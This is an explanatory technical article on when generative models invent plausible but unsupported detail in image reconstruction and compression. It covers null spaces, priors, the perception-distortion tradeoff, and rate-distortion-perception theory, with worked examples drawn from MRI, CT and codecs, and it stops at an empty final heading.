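# When a generative model should invent plausible detail and when it must not

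## How incomplete data leaves gaps that a model fills

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples what images, sounds or texts of some kind are usually like, and can produce new ones. People often use such models to fill in incomplete data. A hospital feeds in a scan that it cut short to save time, or a phone feeds in a small, grainy photograph, and the model returns a sharp, complete image. Part of that image follows from the data and the rest is a guess based on what such images usually look like, but nothing in the image shows which parts are guesses.

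Mathematicians treat many of these tasks as inverse problems. An inverse problem is the task of recovering an object, such as an image, from incomplete or noisy measurements of it. The usual notation is

y = Ax + noise

where x is the unknown object (for an image, a long list of pixel values), y is the list of measurements, and A is the forward model, the known process that turns the object into the measurements. For a blurred photograph, A is the blur. For a medical scanner, A is the physics of the machine. Going from x to y is easy. Going back is hard whenever A discards something, because different objects then produce the same y.

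### Two pixels and one sum

Suppose an image has two pixels and an instrument measures only their sum. If the reading is 10, the true image could be (5, 5), (9, 1), (2, 8) or any other pair that adds up to 10, and no analysis of that reading alone can determine which.

These candidates differ by changes of the form (t, −t), which add an amount to the left pixel and take the same amount from the right one, so the reading stays at 10. Such changes make up the instrument's null space, the set of all changes to an image that leave the measurements unchanged. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the contents of the null space as "invisible" to the imaging system. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini, 2026) gives the general rule that, without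 noise, every image that fits the data is the sum of one part that the measurements fix and another that can come from anywhere in the null space. In the two-pixel case the fixed part is (5, 5), and (9, 1) is (5, 5) plus (4, −4).

Some recent methods build on this split directly. One is the Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model, which Morotti and colleagues set out to improve. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the method keeps the part that the measurements determine and takes only the null-space part from the model. We therefore know which part of the result is a guess, at least when the measurements are clean.

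An obvious safeguard is to run the output back through the forward model and check that the result matches the measurements to within the noise. This requirement is called data consistency, and Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that fields from remote sensing to medical imaging use some version of it. If the forward model adds two values and the measurement is 10, an output of (7, 7) fails because its sum is 14. But (5, 5), (9, 1) and (2, 8) all pass, and at most one of them is correct.

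Noise widens the gap further. Suppose the instrument also takes a second reading, of the difference between the two pixels, but registers only a hundredth of it. Then (9, 1) gives 0.08, (5, 5) gives 0 and (2, 8) gives −0.06. Strictly, the null space has vanished, because every change to the image now alters some reading. But if the noise is around 0.1, the second reading is nearly useless. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a "generalized" null space, which also includes changes that affect the data too weakly to be recovered stably. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination Index* that even when an imaging system is merely noisy, and so technically has no null space, a generative model that cleans up its images can still put false structures into them.

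### What MRI and CT scanners measure

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Each value measures how strongly the image contains stripes of a particular width and direction. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and fine stripes carry the edges and small structures. Specialists call the grid of these values k-space. The scanner typically fills it line by line, and a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns the full grid into an image.

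Filling the grid takes time, and patients move during the scan. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to collect only some of the samples. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner collects a quarter of them. If the software then treats the missing lines as zeros, copies of the anatomy overlap in the image, an effect known as aliasing. Modern scanners have several receiver coils, each with its own pattern of sensitivity across the body, and the differences between coils make up for some of the skipped lines. A prior has to supply the rest, and faster scans leave more for it to supply.

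*What is Computed Tomography?*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that in computed tomography (CT) an X-ray source circles the patient in about a second while detectors on the far side take a "snapshot" at each angle. A computer then works out the cross-section. According to the University of Michigan's *X-Ray Computed Tomography*, one slice takes about 700,000 measurements, from 1,000 angles and 700 detector channels. Each measurement is the total weakening of the beam along one path through the body, so the two-pixel instrument above is in effect a CT scanner with a single ray.

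One way to reduce the radiation dose from X-rays is to measure from fewer angles. The experiments in *Projection-Volume Fidelity Divergence* (2026) used 10, 20 or 25 angles, so few that infinitely many changes to the object would leave the measurements the same. As a rough count, 25 angles with 700 detector channels yield 17,500 measurements, while a typical 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, so at least 244,000 independent ways of altering the image would go unrecorded. The other way to cut the dose is to keep all the angles and weaken the beam. Fewer X-rays then reach each detector, so the readings get noisier and the noise hides faint differences between tissues, as it hid the second reading in the two-pixel case.

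### Priors and the answers they lead to

To pick one image from all the candidates, a method needs a prior: what it assumes, or has learned from other examples, about what objects usually look like. This was true long before neural networks. Classical methods use priors that experts wrote by hand, and many of them search for the image x that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the mismatch with the data. R(x) penalises images that the experts consider unlikely, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. In the two-pixel case, the same instrument reading of 10 can lead to different images. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels gives (5, 5), while a mild penalty on the number of lit pixels gives (10, 0) or (0, 10).

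Learned methods instead take the prior from a collection of earlier images. This prior usually produces a much better guess, but it is still information about other people's bodies. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, all FDA staff, write in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) that if a device did not measure the relevant details, no later processing can recover them. A model can compensate for the loss only with data that are not specific to the patient.

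Bayes' rule describes how the two kinds of information combine:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The probability of an image given the measurements is proportional to how likely that image is to produce them, multiplied by how common such images are. The probabilities of all possible images together form the posterior. Suppose a model has seen many two-pixel images, and of those whose pixels sum to 10, 60% were (9, 1) and 40% were (2, 8), both sharp edges. If only the sum is measured and it is 10, the posterior is 60% for (9, 1) and 40% for (2, 8). A program still has to display one image, and there are three common ways to choose it.

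It can return the posterior mean, the average of all possible images weighted by their probability, which here is (6.2, 3.8). *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) sets out the general result that no estimate has a lower mean squared error. But (6.2, 3.8) never occurs as an image. It averages two sharp edges into a weaker one, and in real pictures this kind of averaging shows up as blur.

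It can return the most probable image, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. That image is (9, 1), which is sharp and the same on every run, but wrong four times in ten. Bhadra and colleagues note that the classical recipe above amounts to a MAP estimate under a hand-written prior.

Or it can return a posterior sample, one complete and realistic image drawn at random from the posterior. The program shows (9, 1) six times in ten and (2, 8) otherwise, so two runs on the same data may disagree. In this example a sample is wrong 48% of the time, more often than the MAP estimate. As a group, samples look the most like real images, but they are less accurate because sampling "does not average possibilities" (*Image Modeling*, 2026). In a test of deblurring photographs of faces in *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026), the average of 64 samples scored 32.49 decibels against the true photograph,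 while individual samples scored 30.61 on average, where a higher score means a closer match.

Diffusion models lend themselves to sampling, but a method in *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) steers an already trained one towards the most probable image instead. The same model can therefore produce either, and a reader who sees only a crisp picture cannot tell whether it is a sample or the most probable image.

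### Errors that look like errors

Classical methods also fill gaps from a prior, but learned methods cause more worry, largely because of what their mistakes look like. Çukur and colleagues reconstructed the same undersampled brain slice in several ways. Two of the classical methods left noise and traces of aliasing, and another left blocky patches. A network trained on fully sampled scans suppressed these faults best and came closer to the reference than the classical methods did, but its image contained "a few subtle synthetic features".

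Radiologists can work with blocks and streaks because they recognise them as faults of the machine and can respond. Granstedt and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects that the software has smoothed a lesion too much and switches the smoothing off. A false structure with the texture of real tissue gives no such cue. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes a CT image that an AI model sharpened from a low-resolution version, with two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. The image looks normal until one compares it with the full-resolution scan, and in practice people use the model because nobody took that scan.

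This is only a tendency, because Kc and colleagues also found hallucinations in the output of a conventional method with a hand-written prior.

### When an error counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" has no agreed definition. Granstedt and colleagues propose to reserve the word for plausible errors, which the intended user could mistake for the truth while doing the intended task. This excludes obvious errors that a user can trace to a known fault of the device. They call a hallucination impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect.

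Whether an error is plausible and whether it is harmful both depend on circumstances. A false diagnosis in a computer-written summary of a patient's records will convince almost anyone except a doctor who knows that patient's history well. A small distortion in an irrelevant part of a scan is benign, but the same distortion over the organ being examined can lead to a misdiagnosis. Even a benign hallucination may matter later if somebody uses the image for another purpose. Granstedt and colleagues focus on plausibility because hospitals already have defences against errors people can see. A new device might make fewer serious errors and still leave patients worse off, because the errors it does make get past those defences. They support this argument with a mock diagram, not patient data, so it is a reason for concern more than a finding.

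*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), a paper on language models, defines hallucination most broadly, as any output that differs from that of a ground-truth function. If the true two-pixel image is (2, 8), the blurred answer (6.2, 3.8) and the sharp answer (9, 1) are both hallucinations under this definition. Under the FDA staff's definition, only (9, 1) is a hallucination, provided that the user can recognise the blur as blur. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also excludes blur and missing texture, but it counts visible artefacts that look like meaningful content.

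A second dispute is whether removing a real structure counts as hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, count only realistic abnormalities that the software has added. They call it a general error when the software replaces a real lesion with healthy tissue. Kc and colleagues count both added and removed structures, which seems the better choice for anyone testing a device. An erased tumour misleads the reader at least as much as an invented one, and a test for additions alone would miss it.

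Researchers also disagree about causes. Tivnan and colleagues hold that hallucination requires a machine-learning model. Bhadra and colleagues attribute it to the prior, whatever its source, and count as hallucinations false structures that no method could have recovered stably from the measurements.

The broad definition's one real advantage is that, when the truth is on file, a computer can apply it by subtracting the truth from the reconstruction. But hardly any reconstruction is exact, so the definition counts practically all of them as hallucinations and is a poor guide to which errors matter. The FDA staff's definition is closer to what a doctor or a judge would want to know, but applying it requires human judgment. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and the threshold probably differs between observers and tasks. Granstedt and colleagues leave the studies that might locate it to others.

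Iagaru and colleagues approach the question mathematically and reach a similar view, that the line between valid reconstruction and hallucination depends on what an application will accept. A detail may be useless for taking measurements and still help with a diagnosis. In creative work, invention may be the purpose. The forward model can show where the gaps are, but not whether a guess is acceptable there. Somebody has to decide which gaps a model may fill for each use. The people who rely on the result need a way to learn that the model filled gaps, and somebody has to be able to check that it stayed within its limits, often with no true image for comparison.

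## Why realistic output costs accuracy

Deciding how far a model may fill gaps involves a trade-off between realism and accuracy that better engineering cannot remove. When several images fit the measurements, the output with the smallest average error usually does not look like a real image, and making it look real raises the error. Blau and Michaeli (2017) gave the first general proof in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, and later papers worked out how much the error must rise.

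### Two ways to score a restored image

Distortion is the average difference between the output image and the true image for the same case. Almost any measure of difference works, as long as it is zero when the two images match.

Realism concerns the whole collection of outputs, whichever case each belongs to. Imagine an observer who sees one image, with an even chance that it is real or a program's output, and has to say which. Blau and Michaeli use the known result that the best possible observer succeeds with probability

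½ + ½ · d(real images, outputs)

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. At 0 the observer can only guess.

A useless program can pass this test. If a hospital's software ignored each patient's measurements and displayed a random scan of somebody else, its realism would be perfect, because every output would be a real scan. The interesting quantity is therefore the lowest distortion that is possible at a given level of realism:

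D(P) = min E[Δ(X, X̂)] subject to d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here X is the true image, X̂ is the output, Δ is the chosen measure of difference and E is the average over cases. p_X and p_X̂ are the distributions of true images and of outputs. P is the largest permitted gap between these distributions, so P = 0 means perfect realism. The minimum is taken over all programs that work from the measurements alone, including those that use random numbers.

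### Why the curve falls

Raising P relaxes the realism requirement, so every program that was allowed before is still allowed, and others may be too. The best program in this larger set cannot be worse than the previous best, so D(P) either falls or stays level.

That result alone is weak, because a flat line would satisfy it, and realism would then require no loss of accuracy. Blau and Michaeli therefore also ask whether, under some measure of distortion, the most accurate program is automatically realistic. This may be true in one particular setting. But if a single program attains the lowest distortion, an arbitrarily small change to the mix of images and measurements is enough to make its outputs unrealistic. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them is unrealistic. Replacing squared error with another measure therefore does not remove the conflict, although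 the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image depicts.

A program's output can be unrealistic even when it isn't blurry. Suppose a signal is 0 in 20% of cases and −1 or 1 in 40% each, and an instrument adds noise with a variance of 1. A program that always picks the most probable value never outputs 0, because −1 or 1 is always more likely. Every output is a value the signal can take, but the zeros, which make up a fifth of the signals, are missing. Blau and Michaeli saw a similar effect with noisy images of handwritten digits and blanks, where one image in eleven was blank. Any particular digit image was far rarer than the blank one, so the most probable answer was blank more often as the noise increased. A program that picks the most probable image can remove a rare lesion from a scan in the same way.

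For most of the usual measures of realism, the curve is also convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. If a weighted coin toss chooses between two programs on the curve for each image, the mixture's distortion is the weighted average of their distortions, and its distance from real images is at most the weighted average of their distances. In practice, the last step towards perfect realism loses the most accuracy.

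Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six measures of distortion. No program had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism on any of the six measures. Among the best programs, those with lower distortion were less realistic, but programs further from the theorem's limit could improve on both.

### At most twice the squared error

Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum mean squared error. The proof uses a reconstruction sampled from the posterior. Collectively, such samples have exactly the distribution of real images, so they are perfectly realistic. For any given measurements, the true image and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, so the average squared distance between them is twice the posterior variance. The posterior mean has the lowest possible squared error, which on average equals that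 variance.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows the doubling. The posterior was 60% for (9, 1) and 40% for (2, 8), and the squared distance between those images is 98. The posterior mean has an average squared error of 23.52. A sample from the posterior is wrong 48% of the time, so its average squared error is 0.48 × 98 = 47.04.

The factor-of-two limit is a loss of 3 decibels on the scale engineers use for image quality. The most realistic programs in Blau and Michaeli's comparison lost nearly that much. In the face-deblurring test described earlier, single samples scored 1.9 decibels below the image made by averaging them, which is within the limit.

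### The exact price

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve for squared error. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape it should take, this distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the grains have to travel. The result is

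D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

where D* is the error of the posterior mean and P* is the distance between the distribution of posterior means and that of real images. These two numbers fix the curve, whatever the images or the instrument.

The derivation starts from the fact that the squared error of any program splits into two parts:

E‖X − X̂‖² = D* + E‖X* − X̂‖²

The first part is the error of the posterior mean X*, which no program can avoid. The second is how far the program's output departs from the posterior mean. To bring a collection of posterior means within distance P of real images, a program has to move it by at least P* − P, and the cheapest route is a straight line. The best program for any P is therefore a blend:

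X̂_P = (1 − P/P*) · X̂₀ + (P/P*) · X*

X̂₀ is the output of the most accurate program among those with perfect realism. Averaging it pixel by pixel with the output of the most accurate program overall gives an image halfway to perfect realism. The extra error grows with the square of the distance moved toward perfect realism, so going halfway adds only a quarter as much error as going all the way.

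Freirich and colleagues tested the method on photographs by blending the outputs of two enlargement programs, EDSR, which is accurate but blurry, and ESRGAN, which is sharper but less accurate. One blend had almost the same error as a third program, SRGAN (18.15 versus 18.09), and was more realistic by their measure.

Newer models need only one network. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) describes a network with an adjustable setting that runs from accurate to realistic. On pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, moving the setting from the accurate end to the realistic end lowered accuracy from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels and improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common realism score for which lower is better, from 13.49 to 9.11. The paper proves that the setting follows the optimal curve only for removing noise from simple bell-curve data.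 For photographs it is an approximation.

### One number and one noisy reading

The simplest useful example has one unknown number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument adds independent noise, also with variance 1, so the reading is y = x + noise.

The posterior mean is y/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5. Its outputs have a variance of only 0.5, while the true values have a variance of 1, so the outputs cluster too closely around zero. The same effect in an image is blur.

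Multiplying the posterior mean by √2 corrects this. The output y/√2 has variance 1, so the outputs have exactly the same distribution as the true values. The error rises to 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which is the lowest any program with perfect realism can achieve. Freirich and colleagues' formula gives the same figure, since P* is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 and its square, 0.086, is added to the posterior mean's error of 0.5.

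Posterior sampling outputs y/2 plus fresh noise of variance 0.5. These outputs also have exactly the right distribution, but their error is 1.0, twice the minimum.

Rescaled outputs and posterior samples look equally realistic on their own, but an observer who also sees the readings can tell them apart. When the reading is 2, the true values scatter around 1 with a variance of 0.5, and so do posterior samples. The rescaled program always outputs 1.41, which is further from zero than the best guess of 1.

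"Realistic" can therefore mean realistic over all outputs or realistic given the measurements. FID measures only realism over all outputs, as Zilberstein and colleagues point out, and the formula for D(P) also covers only that kind. Perfect realism given the measurements requires posterior sampling, so the mean squared error is always twice the minimum. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) also treats the two as separate problems and warns that results for one do not carry over directly to the other.

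Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* that, when measurements are noise-free, a program must be a posterior sampler if its outputs are perfectly realistic, meaning distributed like real images, and always reproduce the measurements (data consistency). Each output then yields its measurements through the same forward model as a real image does, so pairs of output and measurements are distributed like real pairs. Any perfectly realistic program with a lower error than posterior sampling must therefore sometimes contradict noise-free measurements.

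### A thousand patients with the same scan data

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical measurements and 100 of them have a lesion that the measurements do not capture. The posterior probability of a lesion is then 10% for every patient. A lesion scores 1 and healthy tissue scores 0.

| What the program displays | Real lesions shown | False lesions shown | Lesions missed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
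| An independent posterior sample for each patient | about 10 | about 90 | about 90 | 0.18 |
| The most probable image | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| The posterior mean | a shadow at 10% strength in all 1,000 patients | | | 0.09 |

Sampling displays about 100 lesions, which is the right number, but it places them at random, so only about one in ten falls on a patient who has one. The most probable image shows healthy tissue for every patient, so it looks normal but hides every lesion. The posterior mean is the most accurate and the least realistic. It shows a faint shadow in every patient, a tenth as strong as a lesion, which no real patient has. The shadow does convey the 10% risk to a radiologist who can see it and knows how to read it.

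Freirich and colleagues show that when the measurements fully determine part of the image and give no information about the rest, sampling has exactly twice the minimum error, and no other program with perfect realism could do better. They expect such cases to be unusual in practice.

The two kinds of realism differ again when we add a second group. Suppose another 1,000 patients share measurements that look much more suspicious, and 900 of them have the lesion. The most probable image now shows no lesion for anyone in the first group and a lesion for everyone in the second. That makes 1,000 lesions among 2,000 patients, which is the true number, so the collection is perfectly realistic. Its error is still 0.10, with 100 lesions missed and 100 false ones. Posterior sampling is also realistic given the measurements, because it gets the rate right within each group, but its error is nearly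 twice as high at 0.18, with about 180 lesions missed and 180 false ones.

### Realism and uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, count the cost in uncertainty instead of squared error. Their measure is entropy power, which describes how widely a random quantity spreads:

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy and d is the number of pixels. For a single number with a bell-curve distribution, N equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a task is the entropy power of the true image given the measurements, which measures the information the instrument has permanently lost. The uncertainty of a program is the entropy power of its error given the same measurements.

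Cohen and colleagues prove that no program can have less uncertainty than the inherent uncertainty, and that a program with perfect realism given the measurements has at least twice that amount. The error of such a program is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior, and a standard inequality implies that the entropy power of this difference is at least the sum of the entropy powers of the two draws. The minimum factor falls from 2 towards 1 as the realism requirement is relaxed. In the one-number example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 and the posterior sample's uncertainty is 1.0.

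"At least twice" is compatible with Blau and Michaeli's "at most twice" because the two results bound different things. Blau and Michaeli give an upper bound on squared error for realism over all outputs, while Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound on entropy power for realism given the measurements. The rescaled program's error of 0.586 is within the upper bound, and the lower bound does not apply to the program because it is not realistic given the reading.

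The proof assumes continuous quantities with finite entropy, which excludes a lesion that is simply present or absent. Such a lesion has zero entropy power, so the bound, which is twice the entropy power, is also zero and is uninformative for the 1,000 patients. Entropy power also measures spread, not correctness. A program that always returns the same output for the same measurements adds no spread of its own, so it attains the minimum uncertainty even if it puts a false lesion into every scan. Cohen and colleagues treat uncertainty as a measure of hallucination, but it can miss false details that a program produces consistently.

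Cohen and colleagues tested programs ranging from older networks to diffusion models on fourfold enlargement of photographs and on inpainting, which fills in missing regions of a picture. None combined low uncertainty with high realism. *CHEM* (2025) objects that entropy is hard to estimate for large images and that the measure rates a whole model, not a particular output. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and use an upper bound calculated from the spread of the errors. Squared error depends on the same errors, so the close link they report between uncertainty and distortion probably comes partly from the method. A more direct estimate on patches of 9 by 9 pixels showed the same pattern.

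### Why a repeatable realistic answer is unstable

A hospital or a court may want a program that always gives the same answer for the same measurement. Such a program cannot match the posterior exactly, but it can come close by changing its answer abruptly between nearly identical measurements.

Suppose the 1,000 patients' readings differ only in the last decimal place, which is pure noise. A program could show a lesion whenever that digit is 7. It would show about the right number of lesions and produce the same picture each time it ran on the same data. But a tiny change in a reading could make a lesion appear or disappear.

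Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that something like this is unavoidable. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For a repeatable program,

sensitivity ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

where W is the distance between the distribution of real pairs of image and measurements and that of the program's pairs, and m₁ and m₂ are constants that depend on the task. As W approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit. The rescaled program in the one-number example stays stable because its W is not small. It is realistic only over all outputs.

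The theorem guarantees only that some pair of similar inputs gives very different outputs. To see how common the problem is, Ohayon and colleagues changed the pixels of small photographs by at most one grey level out of 255 and enlarged them with a range of programs. On average, the outputs changed more for programs whose input-output pairs were more realistic.

They also altered 1,000 small, noisy photographs of faces, almost invisibly, to make the restored faces look more female. With GFPGAN, a realistic face restorer, the share that a separate classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%, and some faces gained make-up or jewellery. With a blurrier network trained only for accuracy, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary camera noise would rarely push so consistently in one direction. Still, a restorer can give the same output every time and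 add details that the photograph doesn't support.

### Averages and single images

The results on distortion and uncertainty all concern averages, which can hide the cases that matter. If the 1,000 patients are grouped with 99,000 others whose measurements determine whether a lesion is present, the average error of posterior sampling falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, but the program still shows about 90 false lesions and misses about 90 real ones. Averaging over a single image can also hide small details. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels covers less than 0.04% of a 512-by-512 scan, and Iagaru and colleagues warn that common error scores often don't reflect hallucinations of that kind, so they study the worst case for each set of measurements instead of the average over many.

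The theorems predict that about 90 of the 100 displayed lesions are false, but they also don't identify which ones. The real and false lesions look alike and have identical measurements, so no analysis of the scans could separate them.

The right point on the curve depends on the use. Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need low distortion, and Zilberstein and colleagues leave the balance to the user. However, low distortion is an unreliable guide to safety. If a false lesion does one unit of harm and a missed lesion does k units, then across the 1,000 patients the most probable image does 100k units of harm, posterior sampling does 90 + 90k, and marking a lesion in everybody does 900. The most probable image therefore does the least harm when k is below 9, and marking everybody does the least when k is above 9, although its squared error of 0.90 is by far the worst. Posterior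 sampling never does less harm than both alternatives. It may be the best choice in film restoration, where an invented blade of grass harms nobody.

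## Invented detail in compressed images and documents

Most photographs and scanned documents are compressed before people see them. A codec consists of an encoder, which shrinks the file by leaving information out, and a decoder, which turns what remains back into an image. The decoder faces an inverse problem, because many different originals would have produced the same file. Physics limits what an MRI scanner can measure in the time available, but an encoder starts with the complete image, so its designers can choose what to leave out.

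### Bits and accuracy

In 1959 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how few bits a codec needs for a given accuracy. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, write his rate-distortion function as

R(D) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

X is the original, X̂ is the decoder's output and D is the largest permitted average error. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the output contains about the original, which is 0 if the two are unrelated. The minimum is taken over every possible way of turning originals into outputs.

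For a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, with error measured as the average squared difference, the formula becomes R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D), so each extra bit divides the lowest achievable error by four. With no bits, the decoder does best by always returning 0, which gives an error of 1. With 1 bit, the limit is 0.25. If that bit records only the number's sign, the decoder does best by returning 0.80 or −0.80, and the error is 0.36. To approach 0.25, the encoder has to process long runs of numbers together, using one bit per number on average.

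The outputs of this ideal code have a variance of only 0.75, the same shrinkage that appears as blur in restored images. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) explains the blurriness of heavily compressed JPEG photographs in a similar way. When bits are scarce, the most accurate code assigns none to the high frequencies that carry fine detail.

### How many bits realism costs

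Blau and Michaeli added a realism limit to Shannon's formula:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here d and P measure realism as in the previous section, with P = 0 for perfect realism. Restoration programs are limited to what the instrument recorded, so they can only trade realism against accuracy. A codec can also send more bits.

In the bell-curve example, perfect realism requires outputs with a variance of 1. If their correlation with the originals is ρ, the squared error is 2 − 2ρ and the mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)). One bit allows a correlation of √0.75, or 0.866, which gives a squared error of 0.268. This assumes that the encoder and decoder share a supply of random numbers. The last column follows from a result for the case where they don't, in Wagner (2022), *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*.

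| Bits per number | Lowest error | Lowest error with perfect realism and shared random numbers | Lowest error with perfect realism and no shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |

With shared random numbers, perfect realism adds less than 2% to the error at 2 bits per number, about 7% at 1 bit and 100% at 0 bits. A designer can instead use more bits to keep the error at 0.25. Perfect realism then takes 1.05 bits per number with shared random numbers and 1.5 without them. Blau and Michaeli prove that the factor-of-two limit from restoration also holds for compression at any given rate. Lossless compression has no penalty because its output is the original.

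At 0 bits, the output contains no information about the original, but it can still look perfect, like the previous section's random scan of somebody else. The decoder only has to draw a number from the right bell curve.

Blau and Michaeli also solved the case of a stream of ones and zeros in which one symbol in ten is a 1. If the decoder receives no bits, always returning 0 makes it wrong 10% of the time, while producing perfectly realistic output makes it wrong 18% of the time. These error rates match those for the 1,000 patients in the previous section, but here an encoder has access to the original stream and can send information about where the ones are. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, about 0.09 bits per symbol would reduce the realistic decoder's error rate to 10%.

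### What shared random numbers do

A decoder can make its output realistic by adding random detail. If the encoder doesn't share the decoder's randomness, it cannot allow for that detail, and all of it counts as extra error. Yang and Mandt (2026), in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*, note that a posterior sampler is the best such decoder for squared error, which is why the error in the last column of the table is double the lowest error.

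Sharing the random numbers lets the encoder choose among details that the decoder could add. Theis and Wagner (2021), in *A Coding Theorem for the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, use a code that works as follows:

1. Before any message, the encoder and decoder generate the same long list of random candidates, each drawn from the distribution that the outputs should have.
2. The encoder gives each candidate a score. The score is a random number that increases down the list, multiplied by how common the candidate is in general and divided by how common it should be for this original.
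3. The encoder sends the position of the candidate with the lowest score.
4. The decoder looks up that position and returns the candidate.

Good matches and early entries get low scores, so the positions take few bits to send. Sending a position takes fewer than I + log₂(I + 1) + 4 bits on average, where I is the mutual information. For a single number with I = 1 bit, the bound is 6 bits, which is useless, but over a long run of numbers the overhead per number shrinks towards zero. Theis and Wagner used this to prove that codecs can reach the rate in Blau and Michaeli's formula.

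Wagner then showed that, under a strict definition of realism, the formula holds only if shared random numbers are unlimited. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) gives the exact error when they are limited and the data are Gaussian vectors.

Many working codecs use no shared random numbers. In Yang and Mandt's review, one family of diffusion codecs encodes the image in a fixed way and leaves the random choices to the decoder. Another family uses a shared list of candidates, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the information sent, so sending 20 bits at once takes about a million. Designers can split the message into smaller pieces, but each piece adds overhead.

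### Judging one image at a time

In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) observe that no experiment has found a need for large amounts of shared random numbers, even though theory suggests that codecs without them should produce visibly worse images. They attribute this mismatch to the definition of realism used in the theory, which compares whole distributions.

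A decoder without random numbers always turns the same message into the same image, so it can only produce images from a fixed list. Its outputs therefore have a different distribution from real images, even if every image on the list is flawless. But at 1 bit per number, the list for a run of 1,000 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, a figure with 302 digits. People look at images one at a time or in small batches, so they will not notice that such a list is finite.

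Hamdi and colleagues replace the comparison of distributions with a critic, a function δ that gives each output a score for how unnatural it is. The scores must satisfy

Σ p(x) · 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

where p(x) is the probability of x among real data. This prevents a critic from condemning real data too often. At most one real item in 1,024, for example, can score 10 or more. One critic might check the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, because people who fake such a series make the runs too short. Hamdi and colleagues require the average score to stay bounded, however long the data, for every critic that a computer could run.

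Codecs can pass this test at the rate in Blau and Michaeli's formula without shared random numbers. The designers draw the decoder's list once from the distribution of real data, so each entry is realistic on its own. Shared random numbers are needed only if the critic inspects batches whose size grows exponentially with the length of the data. The proof covers data with finitely many possible values, such as pixels, so it applies to a finely rounded version of the bell-curve example. There, a viewer of single outputs should expect an error near 0.268. The 0.5 in the last column applies only to a viewer with an impossibly large collection of outputs.

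This also makes a disagreement about computer-generated random numbers less important. Yang and Mandt treat them as easy to supply, since the encoder and decoder only need to start from the same seed. Hamdi and colleagues reply that these numbers are not random enough under the strict definition, but their own result makes that definition irrelevant to human viewers.

A critic scores an image without access to the original, so a sharp, natural portrait of the wrong person gets the same score as a portrait of the right one.

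### Generative codecs at 16 bits

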